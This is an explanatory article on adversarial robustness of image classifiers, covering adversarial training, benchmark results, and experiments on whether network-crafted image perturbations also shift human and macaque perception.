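# Are human perceptual invariances a valid target for adversarial robustness training of vision models?

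## What does it mean to use human invariance as a training target?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one category from a fixed list, such as "panda" or "garbage truck". Since 2013 researchers have known that very slight changes to an image can make such a network misclassify it. A small change of this kind is called an adversarial perturbation. It is found by optimisation and is meant to change how a model or a person classifies the image. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed images until it gives the same answer with and without the perturbation.

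The argument for adversarial training is that a human viewer still calls the altered picture a panda, so the network should too. Vision scientists would say that people are invariant to the change, meaning they give the same response to different images. The opposite of invariance is sensitivity. Adversarial training tries to give the network an invariance that people supposedly already have, and whether that is a sound aim depends on what the network is supposed to copy from people.

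### One altered photograph

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attacked GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google. A digital photograph stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The attack changed each number by about one, in whichever direction would increase the network's error. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the result, a photograph of a panda that the network classifies as a gibbon after an "unnoticeable" perturbation.

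Such a small change can have a large effect because an image has so many pixel values. Suppose a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs whose weights have an average magnitude of $m$. If an attacker shifts each input by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction increases the sum, the sum grows by $\varepsilon m n$. This increase is proportional to the number of inputs, and a modest colour photograph has about 150,000. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that random noise of the same size does little damage because its effects on the sum tend to cancel.

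The panda attack was untargeted, meaning it raised the network's error on the correct category without specifying which wrong category the network should choose. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong category in advance and lowers the network's error on that one. The panda attack was also a white-box attack, since it used the network's own gradients. An attacker without access to those gradients can compute the perturbation on a different network and try it on the one they want to fool, which is called a transfer attack. Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so every attack on a person is a transfer attack.

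### How large is "small"?

Researchers limit the attacker with a pixel budget, the largest perturbation allowed, and measure the perturbation with a norm. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L-infinity budget of 4/255 lets each value change by at most four grey levels. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 budget limits the overall size of the perturbation, but the attacker can make small changes to many pixel values or larger changes to a few.

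L2 figures mean little to the eye until one converts them. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1,

$$\text{L2 size} = \text{root-mean-square change} \times \sqrt{\text{number of pixel values}}.$$

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. An L2 budget of 3 therefore allows a root-mean-square change of 3/388, or about 2 grey levels out of 255, and a budget of 30 allows about 20. The same calculation lets us compare budgets across common benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 pixel images in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has full-sized photographs in a thousand.

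| Image | Budget | Root-mean-square change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | L2 of 0.5 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | L-infinity of 8/255 | at most 8 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | L2 of 2 | 1.3 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | L2 of 3 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | L2 of 30 | 19.7 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | L-infinity of 4/255 | at most 4 |

An average can mislead, though, because changes with the same L2 norm can look very different to a viewer. An attacker with an L2 budget of 30 could add faint grain to the whole photograph, or could turn only a patch of 300 pixels, about 17 on a side, from black to white. L2 budgets also do not carry over between image sizes. A change with an L2 norm of 3 is nearly invisible on an ImageNet photograph but comes to about 14 grey levels per value on a CIFAR-10 picture.

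### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. Ordinary training looks for network weights $\theta$ that make the average loss $L$ small, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's answer moves away from the correct label $y$ for image $x$. Adversarial training puts an opponent inside the average:

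$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget $\varepsilon$ that raises the loss most. Training then adjusts the weights so that even this worst case produces a small loss, which is the outer minimization.

Nobody can search all perturbations, so the inner part is usually approximated with projected gradient descent, which in effect repeats the one-step panda attack in small steps. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used typical settings for CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and ten steps of 2/255 each. The procedure for one training image runs as follows.

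1. Add a random perturbation that lies within the budget, so that each pixel value starts up to eight grey levels away from its original.
2. Run the network on the perturbed image and compute the loss against the original label.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, which gives for each pixel value the direction that would increase the loss.
4. Move every pixel value two grey levels in that direction, whatever the size of its gradient.
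5. Pull back any value that has strayed more than eight levels from the original. This is the projection.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until ten rounds are complete, then update the network's weights on the resulting image, still with the original label.

If a pixel value is originally 120, the random start puts it at 123, and the loss keeps rising as the value goes up, the steps take it to 125, then 127, then 129. The projection then returns it to the upper limit of 128, where it stays. Ten steps of two levels are enough to move a value from one edge of its permitted range to the other. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a ten-step attack makes each round of training take about nine times as much computing time as an ordinary round.

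Projected gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues tested it by restarting the attack 100,000 times from random points around each of several test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, and concluded that much worse perturbations, if they exist, are hard to find by following gradients. Later attacks have lowered their reported CIFAR-10 accuracy only from 46% to 44%, so the conclusion has held up fairly well for their training method.

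### Robust accuracy in late 2026

A robust model, meaning one that has had adversarial training, is still far from perfect. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still classify correctly under attack. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are refined versions of projected gradient descent, one looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, and one uses random search without gradients. A model is counted as correct on an image only if all four attacks fail. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still describes AutoAttack as the benchmark's standard tool.

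In April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues led the leaderboard for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. It had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. The network of Mądry and colleagues had 44.04% robust accuracy. A standard model without adversarial training classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones. Progress has slowed considerably. The leaderboard's newest entry was from 2024 when Bunzel (2026) surveyed it in July for *VanillaBench*.

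For ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, Bunzel lists a top score of 62.12%, with 78.80% on unaltered images. The top score may be somewhat generous, because the model uses an add-on called MeanSparse, which damps small variations inside the network, and on CIFAR-10 an attack tailored to MeanSparse cut its score from 75.28% to 73.10%. *RobustBench* calls for such outside checks so that defences do not merely adapt to AutoAttack. The best published ImageNet result is not on the leaderboard. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a network with a billion parameters, trained on more than a billion web images, that reached 71.0% under AutoAttack and 83.9% on unaltered images. The gain of more than eleven points over the previous best came chiefly from scale.

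Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared thirty robust ImageNet models with standard models of matching architecture and found an average gap of 8.5 percentage points. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) perturbed the images given to two newer systems that answer questions about images, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision. Both lost accuracy. Llama started with lower accuracy than LLaVA but lost less of it.

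### Where people enter the formula

The min-max formula applies the original image's label $y$ to every image within the budget $\varepsilon$, which assumes that people would still give those images the same label. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this shortcut. They compared adversarial training to a procedure in which people label new images selected by the network, except that a rule of thumb replaces the people and gives each perturbed image the label of the original next to it.

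The justification for training a model to copy human invariance depends on the size of the perturbation budget. An 8-bit image format discards any difference below one grey level, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to one. The format does record differences of four or eight grey levels, so the justification for ignoring those rests on human perception. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed changes of a quarter of the full brightness range on handwritten digits, and remarked that people can read such images without difficulty. Mądry and colleagues later chose their set of allowed perturbations to capture "perceptual similarity", and left better measures of it to future research.

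Perceptual similarity can mean that a viewer cannot tell two pictures apart, or that the viewer sees the difference clearly but still names the same object, as with a photograph of a panda that has visible grain. Adversarial training needs only the second, weaker condition, so a perturbation does not have to be invisible for the training to make sense.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made explicit the assumption behind norm-bounded training: if $x^*$ lies within the budget around $x$, then $O(x^*) = O(x)$. Here $O(x)$ is the human reference label, the category that people assign to image $x$, taken as the correct answer. If people can't make sense of the image, $O(x)$ is a separate "garbage" class. In their experiments, they approximated $O$ with a panel of people and treated an image as having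 changed category when at least 70% of the panel agreed on a new label.

Given $O$, a model $f$ that classifies the original image correctly can fail in two ways on a nearby image $x^*$. It is too sensitive if its label changes but $O$'s label does not, as with the panda. It is too invariant if $O$'s label changes to another category but the model's does not. In an example from Tramèr and colleagues, changing only 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 for human readers, but overly invariant models still classify it as a 3. A small table can show all the combinations.

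| | People's label stays the same | People's label changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer stays the same | Correct | Too invariant, yet the benchmark counts it as correct |
| Model's answer changes | Too sensitive | Correct if the model's new answer matches people's, yet the benchmark counts it as an error |

If the human assumption holds, the right-hand column is empty, and the training formula and the benchmark both measure what they should. If it fails for some images, both reward the wrong behaviour on those images. The formula penalises any change of answer within the budget, even when people would change theirs. Images in the right-hand column that keep their old benchmark label are invalid adversarial images, because the benchmark still scores them by a category people no longer assign them to. Such images do occur at the budgets in use, and how often is an empirical question.

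### Three claims inside one question

"Human invariance as a target" can mean a standard for labels, an upper limit on performance or a pattern for the network to copy. People debating it often switch between these meanings, although each needs its own evidence.

When human judgement is the label standard, the correct label is the one people give. This is plausible for much of object recognition. Whether a scrawl is a 3 or a 5 depends on how readers interpret it, and human annotators labelled the image collections in the first place. The claim is better supported if people agree with one another about perturbed images and give the same answers under different conditions. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) measured agreement on unusually difficult images. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of classifiers gave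 conflicting answers and asked people to choose between the two categories. Participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. So people share an answer for most of these images, though with considerable noise.

The label standard is weaker where people's answers depend on viewing conditions. In earlier experiments summarised by Bartoldson and colleagues, perturbations computed on standard models misled people only when they had little time to view the picture, whereas some computed on robust models misled them even when they had plenty of time. $O(x)$ must therefore specify a viewing time, since short and long viewing may give different standards. The claim also fails wherever an independent fact fixes the answer. For example, whether a scan shows a tumour does not depend on a radiologist's judgement, which is only evidence about the label.

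Engineers can use human performance as a ceiling on the robust accuracy they hope for. Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to classify CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had produced against their best network. In this small study, people agreed with the original labels about 90% of the time, compared with 74% for the network. The researchers also extrapolated from many training runs and found that robust accuracy should level off near 90%, and that reaching the human figure with existing methods would take roughly 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. Such a ceiling would be credible if human accuracy stayed the same across attacks, image sets and groups of viewers.

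Bartoldson and colleagues attribute people's 10% shortfall on adversarial images to invalid images, which no longer fit their original labels. If they are right, the 90% human accuracy reflects a fault in the scoring and is weak evidence of a limit on human vision. A network that scored 97% would have to keep the original label on many images where people had rightly dropped it. Treating 90% as a human ceiling also conflicts with using people's shared judgement to define the correct answer. Under that definition, people cannot be wrong about an image on which they agree, so their accuracy under attack is 100% apart from disagreement among themselves. The comparison between people and networks is also uneven, because the perturbations came from a white-box attack on the network and affected people only by transfer. An attack computed against human vision, if anyone could build one, might lower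 human accuracy further.

The remaining claim, about mechanism, is that human or primate vision already solves the problem, so a network that copies its pattern of responses should become robust. One way to test this is to train a network on human judgements or on recordings from monkeys' visual neurons, and see whether its accuracy under AutoAttack rises above that of a comparable network trained without them. Another is to check whether networks made robust by adversarial training start to classify as people do, which they should if robustness and human vision share a solution.

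On this second test the evidence is mixed. Reznik and colleagues review experiments in which images designed to steer robust networks also shifted people's answers and the activity of monkeys' visual neurons, in some cases more strongly than images designed using standard networks. They note that a partial overlap between the networks and biological vision would be enough to produce such effects. To find where the overlap ends, they tested 17 robust models from RobustBench that had not been used to make the 1,008 contested images. On these images, the models matched individual participants' choices 67.3% of the time, well above chance but 14 points below the rate at which participants matched one another. Adversarial training thus seems to bring networks closer to human categories but leave a gap that human disagreement does not explain. Even a network that closed this gap would reproduce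 people's mistakes as well as their strengths, so the case for copying people is weakest for tasks in which they err systematically and the right answer does not depend on human judgment.

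## Can small image changes push people toward the wrong category?

Until 2018, nobody had thoroughly tested whether small, well-chosen perturbations change how people categorize images. Three studies have since shown people images with perturbations computed using neural networks. The smallest effect was a shift of two percentage points in a forced choice. In the largest, about 90% of answers no longer gave the original category. Much of this difference seems to depend on which networks were used to compute the perturbations.

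### Images flashed for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, expected a perturbation to be more likely to fool people if it fooled many networks and relied only on detail the eye can detect. They therefore adjusted each image's pixels to raise the average score that ten image classifiers gave to a chosen wrong category. For the main comparison, they kept only the images that fooled all ten.

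They placed a model of the retina in front of each network. The eye resolves fine detail only near the centre of gaze, so this layer blurred the image more and more toward its edges. They set the amount of blur using measurements of visual acuity in macaques and the viewer's distance from the screen, 61 centimetres. The attack's gradients passed back through the blur, so changing fine detail at the edges that a viewer could not see did not help the attack.

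Thirty-eight people sorted pictures into two categories by pressing one of two buttons. Each session used one pair of categories, either dog and cat, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. Each trial began with a cross in the middle of the screen, followed by the picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions) and then ten high-contrast random patterns, called masks, for 20 milliseconds each. The masks cut short the brain's processing of the picture. The short exposure kept people from scoring almost perfectly, which would have hidden a small effect. It also limited the feedback between brain areas, so that vision worked more like a network that passes information in one direction only.

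The perturbations had an L-infinity budget of 32 grey levels, eight times the usual ImageNet benchmark budget of 4/255, and people could see them. Elsayed and colleagues chose a large budget to make an effect more likely, but tried to keep it small enough that someone with unlimited time would still name the original animal or vegetable.

Any visible grain makes a briefly shown picture harder to recognise, so a drop in accuracy alone would not show much. As a control, the researchers also turned the perturbation upside down before adding it to the same picture. The flipped perturbation has the same size and nearly the same statistics, but its parts no longer line up with the parts of the image. That alignment is crucial for networks. On two networks not used to make the perturbations, the upright versions succeeded on 57% to 89% of images, while the flipped versions changed the answer on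 at most 1.5%.

People also did worse with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. The difference was clear for pets and vegetables (p < 0.001 for both) and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Across the three groups, 61 of 91 individual comparisons went in the expected direction, though some people contributed to more than one group. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) later reanalysed these data and estimated the rise in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points, a medium-sized effect (Cohen's d = 0.66, an average difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation).

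In another condition, neither available answer was correct, so general damage to the picture could not favour either one. A participant choosing between "dog" and "cat" might see an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed toward "dog", this time with a budget of 40 grey levels. People still chose the targeted category more than half the time in all three groups. The bias was largest for spiders and snakes, smaller for pets and smallest for vegetables. It was significant among the fastest answers but not the slowest, so people were probably not studying the picture and then guessing what the experimenter wanted.

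These results show that the perturbations pushed hurried viewers in a particular direction, but they are less informative about how people see without time pressure. Elsayed and colleagues had little direct evidence that people with more time would recover the original category. They asked 13 people by email to look at leisure at one spider that participants often took for a snake, and otherwise invited readers to judge the printed examples. When Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the dog-or-cat task without a time limit, people still made somewhat more errors with the upright perturbation (13.5%) than with the flipped one (8.9%). They conceded that, at this perturbation size, some of the original effect might come from perturbations that happen to cover the parts of the picture people need. The flipped control cannot rule this out, because flipping a perturbation moves it off those parts.

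### Choosing between two nearly identical pictures

All seven researchers behind the 2018 experiment joined a larger team for the 2023 follow-up. They wanted to use perturbations as small as those that had made adversarial examples famous, and to let people look for as long as they liked. Earlier work with human viewers had mostly used plainly visible patterns. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers argued in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that even with such patterns, people agree with networks only weakly, and that the agreement depends on the choice of images and the design of the experiment.

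People with unlimited time to view a faintly perturbed picture simply name the object in it. The new design instead asked participants to compare two versions of the same photograph, shown side by side until they answered. For example, they saw two pictures of the same omelette and had to say which looked more like a cat. Because the pictures differed only in their perturbations, recognizing the omelette didn't help participants choose.

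Veerabadran and colleagues made the perturbations with six networks and used L-infinity budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels. Between 389 and 396 people took part in each of the three main experiments. Each person judged 96 pairs, plus eight with an obvious answer to catch inattentive participants. The table gives the 95% confidence interval for the share of choices that agreed with the networks, averaged over the four budgets, where guessing would give 50%.

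| Experiment | The two versions of one photograph | Question | Choices that agreed with the networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat made more cat-like to the networks, and the same cat made less so | Which is more cat-like? | 53–55% |
| 3 | Another object perturbed toward "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Which is more cat-like? | 55–57% |
| 4 | Another object perturbed toward "cat", and the same object perturbed toward "truck" | Which is more cat-like? In other blocks, which is more truck-like? | 55–57% |

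The experiments also used other categories, including dogs, birds, bottles, sheep and clocks. Participants showed a bias above chance in every category tested, and the bias grew with the maximum perturbation size. It was still detectable at 2 grey levels, where participants in Experiment 4 made the predicted choice 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A network that had not been used to create the perturbations made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time.

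Each design has a weakness that another addresses. A perturbation that makes a cat more cat-like may only sharpen the photograph, which could explain Experiment 2 even if people and models share no sense of what a cat looks like. In Experiment 3, the targeted perturbation and its mirrored control have the same statistics. This control is stricter than the upside-down one used in 2018, because the left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. But it doesn't make the two versions equally visible. In a separate test, people saw the targeted version as more distorted, although distortion did not explain their choices. Experiment 4 avoids the problem by asking different questions about the same pictures. If people always picked the more distorted picture, they would pick the same one whether the question was about cats or trucks, but their choices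 changed to match the question.

In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, a summary for Google DeepMind, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. They compare the effect to other weak perceptual signals that influence decisions without reaching awareness. When people had to classify a single perturbed picture, they made few errors even at 16 grey levels. The perturbation only affected how they ranked two wrong answers.

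Veerabadran and colleagues checked how the bias of a few percentage points was spread across the images in Experiment 4 and found no sign that outliers produced it. People did not respond more to perturbations that stood out, such as texture added to a plain sky. Images that strongly shifted the output of a network not used to make the perturbations also tended to shift people's choices more, but the rank correlations were modest, between 0.13 and 0.29. So although the bias is real, a network's response to a particular picture predicts people's response to it rather poorly.

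### What do people and networks both respond to?

Perturbations made to fool a network may also affect people because the network's architecture resembles that of the human visual system. The visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image and combine the results in stages. Veerabadran and colleagues tested this explanation by building perturbations from convolutional networks and from self-attention networks, which cut the image into patches and exchange information between every pair of patches. Self-attention networks came from language processing and do not resemble the visual cortex in this respect. Both kinds of perturbation affected people, with a bias of 51.5% for the convolutional networks and 52.5% for the self-attention networks, a difference that could be due to chance.

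The team concluded that people and networks are both sensitive to higher-order statistics of natural images, which are regularities in the relations among many pixels, such as a contour along the side of a face. Simpler statistics, such as brightness and contrast, can be computed from individual pixel values, and the similarity of neighbouring pixels can be computed from pairs. A network trained on millions of photographs learns higher-order regularities because they help predict categories, and a visual system that develops in the same world might learn many of the same ones.

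The evidence for this comes mostly from a fifth experiment, which had 396 participants and used a perturbation budget of 16 grey levels. Participants compared a perturbation from the self-attention networks with one from the convolutional networks, both aimed at the same wrong category. They chose the self-attention version as more like the target by a margin of 10 to 13 percentage points. The two sets of images did not differ detectably in brightness or contrast, but the self-attention perturbations contained more edges, often along the outlines of objects in the photograph. Participants tended to choose whichever perturbation in a pair had more edges.

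That last correlation was only 0.16, so edge strength accounts for a small part of people's choices. None of these experiments directly tested a particular statistic by adding or removing it while holding the others constant. The flipped and mirrored controls also support the conclusion. They preserve a perturbation's own statistics but destroy its fit with the photograph, so the effect on people's choices must depend on the combination of the two. "Higher-order statistics" is a fair name for that combination, but the term covers many possible features and doesn't specify which of them people use.

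### Perturbations from robust networks

The perturbations discussed so far came mainly from networks without adversarial training. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested perturbations generated using robust networks. They used a standard ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer convolutional network, and three versions adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. With each model, they attacked photographs by projected gradient descent, using L2 budgets from 0.1 to 50.

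The human task was harder to game than a choice between two buttons. On each trial one of the 119 participants saw a single picture for 200 milliseconds, then a blank grey screen, and then nine labelled buttons for dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. No mask followed the picture and there was no time limit on the answer. Trials with a plain circle or triangle measured how often each person's attention lapsed. If a person presses a random button on a share $\gamma$ of trials, and picks a given category on a share $\hat{p}$ of them, the corrected share is

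$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - \gamma/9}{1-\gamma}.$$

For someone who lapses on 5% of trials, the correction raises an observed 60% to 62.6%. The average lapse rate was 4.9% and the median was zero, so the correction hardly affects the results.

Untargeted perturbations from the standard network had very little effect on people, even at a budget of 30. With perturbations of the same budget from the network trained at 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. Random changes of size 30 barely raised people's error rate, from 11.6% for unaltered photographs to 13.4%, according to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, the conference version of the paper.

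Gaziv and colleagues could often steer people toward a specific wrong category. At a perturbation budget of 30, people chose the category the researchers had picked in advance about 60% of the time. Random guessing would produce that choice 11% of the time, but a more relevant baseline is the error rate on unaltered photographs. People misclassified 11.6% of those, so each of the eight wrong categories would receive only about 1.5% of answers if errors were spread evenly. Targeting also worked with other starting images. People chose the target category 51% of the time for pictures of the same animals from another source, 55% for miscellaneous photographs and 70% for images of pure noise.

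As a baseline, the team blended each starting photograph with a random photograph from the target category until the change reached the permitted size, or budget. Blending had no effect on people's choices up to a budget of 30. Raising the share of target answers past 10% took a budget of 47 with blending, compared with 9 for changes made using the network trained at 3 and 11 for those made using the network trained at 10. Changes made using the standard network never raised the share past 10%.

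The effect on people depends on the strength of adversarial training, but stronger training does not always increase it. Perturbations from the network trained at strength 1 affected people less than those from the network trained at strength 3. For a given budget, untargeted perturbations from the network trained at strength 10 also affected people less than those from the network trained at 3. Perturbations from networks trained against L-infinity attacks, which dominate the leaderboards, steered people significantly less than those from networks trained against L2 attacks. The 90% figure comes from one well-chosen network and should not be taken to represent robust networks in general.

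The rate of disruption stayed largely unchanged when the team varied the exposure from 100 to 800 milliseconds, using untargeted perturbations with a budget of 20. In the 2018 experiments, by contrast, the effect seemed to depend on brief exposure. At 800 milliseconds a viewer has time for feedback between brain areas and for a second or third glance, so these perturbations affect ordinary vision too.

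People were still more stable than the networks. Gaziv and colleagues compared them with a second network that had the same design and training as the one used to create the perturbations, but a different random starting point. The perturbations were therefore a transfer attack on both people and the second network, rather than a white-box attack on the network. It typically took about twice the perturbation budget to make people lose the original category as often as the second network did. This factor of two may overstate how much more stable people are, because the second network was more similar to the attacking network than a person is.

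### Why robust networks find changes that people see

An adversarial attack alters an image in the direction that most changes the network's output, so its effect on people depends on what the network relies on. Adversarial training changes what the network relies on, as a simplified case shows.

Suppose a network tells dogs from cats by the sign of one feature, a weighted sum of pixel values whose weights have an L2 norm of one. The feature averages $+\mu$ on dogs and $-\mu$ on cats. An attacker with an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$ can shift the sum by at most $\varepsilon$, by adding or subtracting a faint copy of the weight pattern. If $\mu = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 3$, the attacker can move a typical dog from +0.5 to −2.5, so the network labels it a cat. If $\mu = 10$, the same attack only lowers the dog to +7, and the label doesn't change.

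Standard training uses both features because both help predict the label. The weak feature may be a very reliable predictor, and a network can give it so much weight that a tiny change in it decides the answer. Adversarial training discourages reliance on the weak feature, because the simulated attacker reverses it every time. The network is left relying on features that differ a lot between real dogs and real cats. An attack on the robust network has to change those features, which takes a larger perturbation and alters the picture more, for example in its outlines, markings or fur.

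This argument explains the size of the changes, but it doesn't guarantee that people use the same features as the network. A network could in principle learn large features that mean nothing to a person, so this has to be tested empirically. Researchers say a network has "perceptually aligned gradients" if following its gradient toward "cat" makes a picture look more like a cat to a person. *Adversarial Alignment* (2023) proposes making this an explicit goal, so that a successful attack on a robust model would have to alter the features people use to identify what's in an image. The paper argues that such attacks would lose their usefulness because they would be as likely to affect people as models.

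Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, tested the alignment between robust models and human perception by reversing the attack. They used a robust ResNet-50 to change photographs of 16 kinds of animal in ways that raised its score for the correct category, then showed them to 62 people for 17 milliseconds each. Accuracy rose from 75% on the originals to 84% at an L2 budget of 20. Three ordinary tools for improving contrast and lighting had no significant effect, though they made larger changes, with average L2 sizes of 26 to 106. Perturbations that only damage images could not improve accuracy, so the network must have learned something about which parts of a picture people use to recognise an animal.

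The enhanced images also helped novices learn to tell four moth species apart. Those trained on a course of easier and enhanced images later scored 60% on unaltered photographs, compared with 47% for a control group and 25% for guessing. For one species, the network had enlarged the distinctive wing spots, which may have shown learners where to look. Gaziv and DiCarlo also co-wrote this study, so it extends their finding but is not an independent replication.

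### Is a budget of 30 small?

One objection is that these images are no longer adversarial examples in the usual sense. A budget of 30 is ten times the budget used in the network's adversarial training, and it allows an average change of about 20 grey levels per pixel value. Changes that large might replace the dog with a visible cat, in which case people who report a cat would be correct.

Gaziv and colleagues reply that 30 is far below the distance between two typical natural images, about 130 on the same scale. They add that people had seemed stable in this range, because random noise of the same size has almost no effect on them.

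The comparison with noise is weaker than it looks, because stability against random changes is poor evidence of stability against deliberately chosen ones, in people as in networks. Random noise also has little effect on networks, yet researchers can still find small changes that fool them.

The distance of 130 is also a doubtful basis for comparison. Most of the distance between two photographs comes from where their light and dark areas are, so two pictures of the same dog in different places can be as far apart as a dog and a crab. Squared L2 distance also adds up over the image area, so a budget of 30 is enough to replace about (30/130)², or 5%, of a photograph with pixels from a different one. In an image 224 pixels wide, that is a square about 52 pixels on a side, large enough for the face of a small animal, which people would probably notice.

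The blending baseline only partly addresses this. At a budget of 30, blending moves each photograph about 23% of the way to the other one, which leaves a faint ghost over the whole picture. Spreading the target's pixels evenly like this achieves nothing, so the robust network must be using its budget far more effectively. A tougher comparison would let a person with photo-editing software repaint the animal within the same budget. Robust networks do seem to edit content this way. In one of the photographs that Talbot and colleagues enhanced, the network blurred or nearly erased the buffalo behind an antelope.

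So the objection is largely right about the pictures. If people's answers set the correct label, an altered picture of a dog that people call a cat after a good look is a picture of a cat. The 90% should therefore count as evidence that the original label no longer holds at budgets near 30.

However, size alone clearly does not determine whether a perturbation affects people. Perturbations from standard and robust models had the same budget, but only those from robust models changed what people reported. The earlier experiments also support this conclusion, although they differ from the later ones in too many ways for an exact comparison. The 2018 limit of 32 grey levels allowed a larger average change than an L2 budget of 30, but those perturbations raised errors by less than ten percentage points.

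The evidence supports the assumption behind adversarial training better at the budgets typically used for training. Perturbations from the most effective network needed an L2 budget of about 9 before 10% of people's answers matched the chosen target, three times the budget of 3 used to train that network. With L-infinity budgets up to 16 grey levels, perturbations from standard networks left people's direct answers mostly unchanged. In tests with these attacks, people usually kept the original category for full-sized photographs within the training budget. The side-by-side choices show that people are still sensitive to the changes, but adversarial training only needs the category to stay the same.

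That margin could shrink, because Gaziv and colleagues probed human vision with an imperfect model of it and so describe their figures as lower bounds on human sensitivity. A network closer to human vision might find smaller changes that mislead people. The researchers also leave open whether every photograph has such a small change and how far the same changes mislead different people. Some images had answers from only two participants, so the data are better evidence about averages than about any single picture or viewer.

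### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

Later studies have mostly extended the method, and few have directly repeated the original measurements. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generates images on a network's boundary between two categories. People disagree about how to classify these images, and the study uses them to examine how individuals differ and to steer their choices. This begins to address whether people share the same vulnerabilities or have different ones, which can't be determined from results averaged across people.

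*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used perturbations with a budget of 5, which a pilot experiment had placed below the level at which people detect the noise. It used existing brain scans and network-based models of brain areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies and scenes. Perturbations computed on robust versions of these models, but not on standard versions, followed directions that make sense for the areas concerned. The paper treats the effect of such patterns on the brain's own responses as unknown, so it supports the explanation of why robust networks transfer better but does not show that invisible changes alter what people see.

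The contested images of Reznik and colleagues show how much robust networks and people can still disagree despite such transfer. Each of the four robust networks behind those images matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images designed around it, no better than guessing. The majority view of other participants, by contrast, predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time. A robust network can thus lead people from "dog" to "cat" near one photograph and still place the boundary between categories differently from people on other images.

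People's answers also cannot show where in the visual system a perturbation takes effect. *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025) applies the method to macaques, in which researchers can record directly from neurons.

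## Are macaques and their visual neurons any more stable?

To see how a perturbation affects a primate's visual system, researchers usually record from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of macaques. IT is the last stage of the primate pathway for recognising objects, and signals from the eye reach it after about six stages of processing. Single IT neurons respond to fairly complex features. Many fire more strongly for certain kinds of object, such as faces or hands, and those that prefer faces cluster in small regions called face patches.

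An object's category has to come from the joint activity of many IT neurons, because no single one identifies the object. In earlier experiments, simple weighted sums of IT firing rates accurately predicted human recognition performance. An image classifier similarly ends with a layer of units whose weighted sums give a score for each category. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats IT as a loose equivalent of that layer.

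Experiments since 2020 show that small image changes alter the responses of macaque visual neurons considerably, more than expected if primate vision were as stable as it seems. How this affects the animal's perception is much less clear.

### Faces altered to match a neural response

Researchers can't compute gradients through a monkey's brain, or a person's, so Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial images for the primate brain*, built a model of the neurons that did allow this. They recorded how 22 face-patch neurons responded to a few thousand pictures. They then took ResNet-101, a standard image classifier, removed its final layer and fitted a weighted sum of its internal features to each neuron's firing rate. The resulting model predicted the 22 neurons' firing rates from an image.

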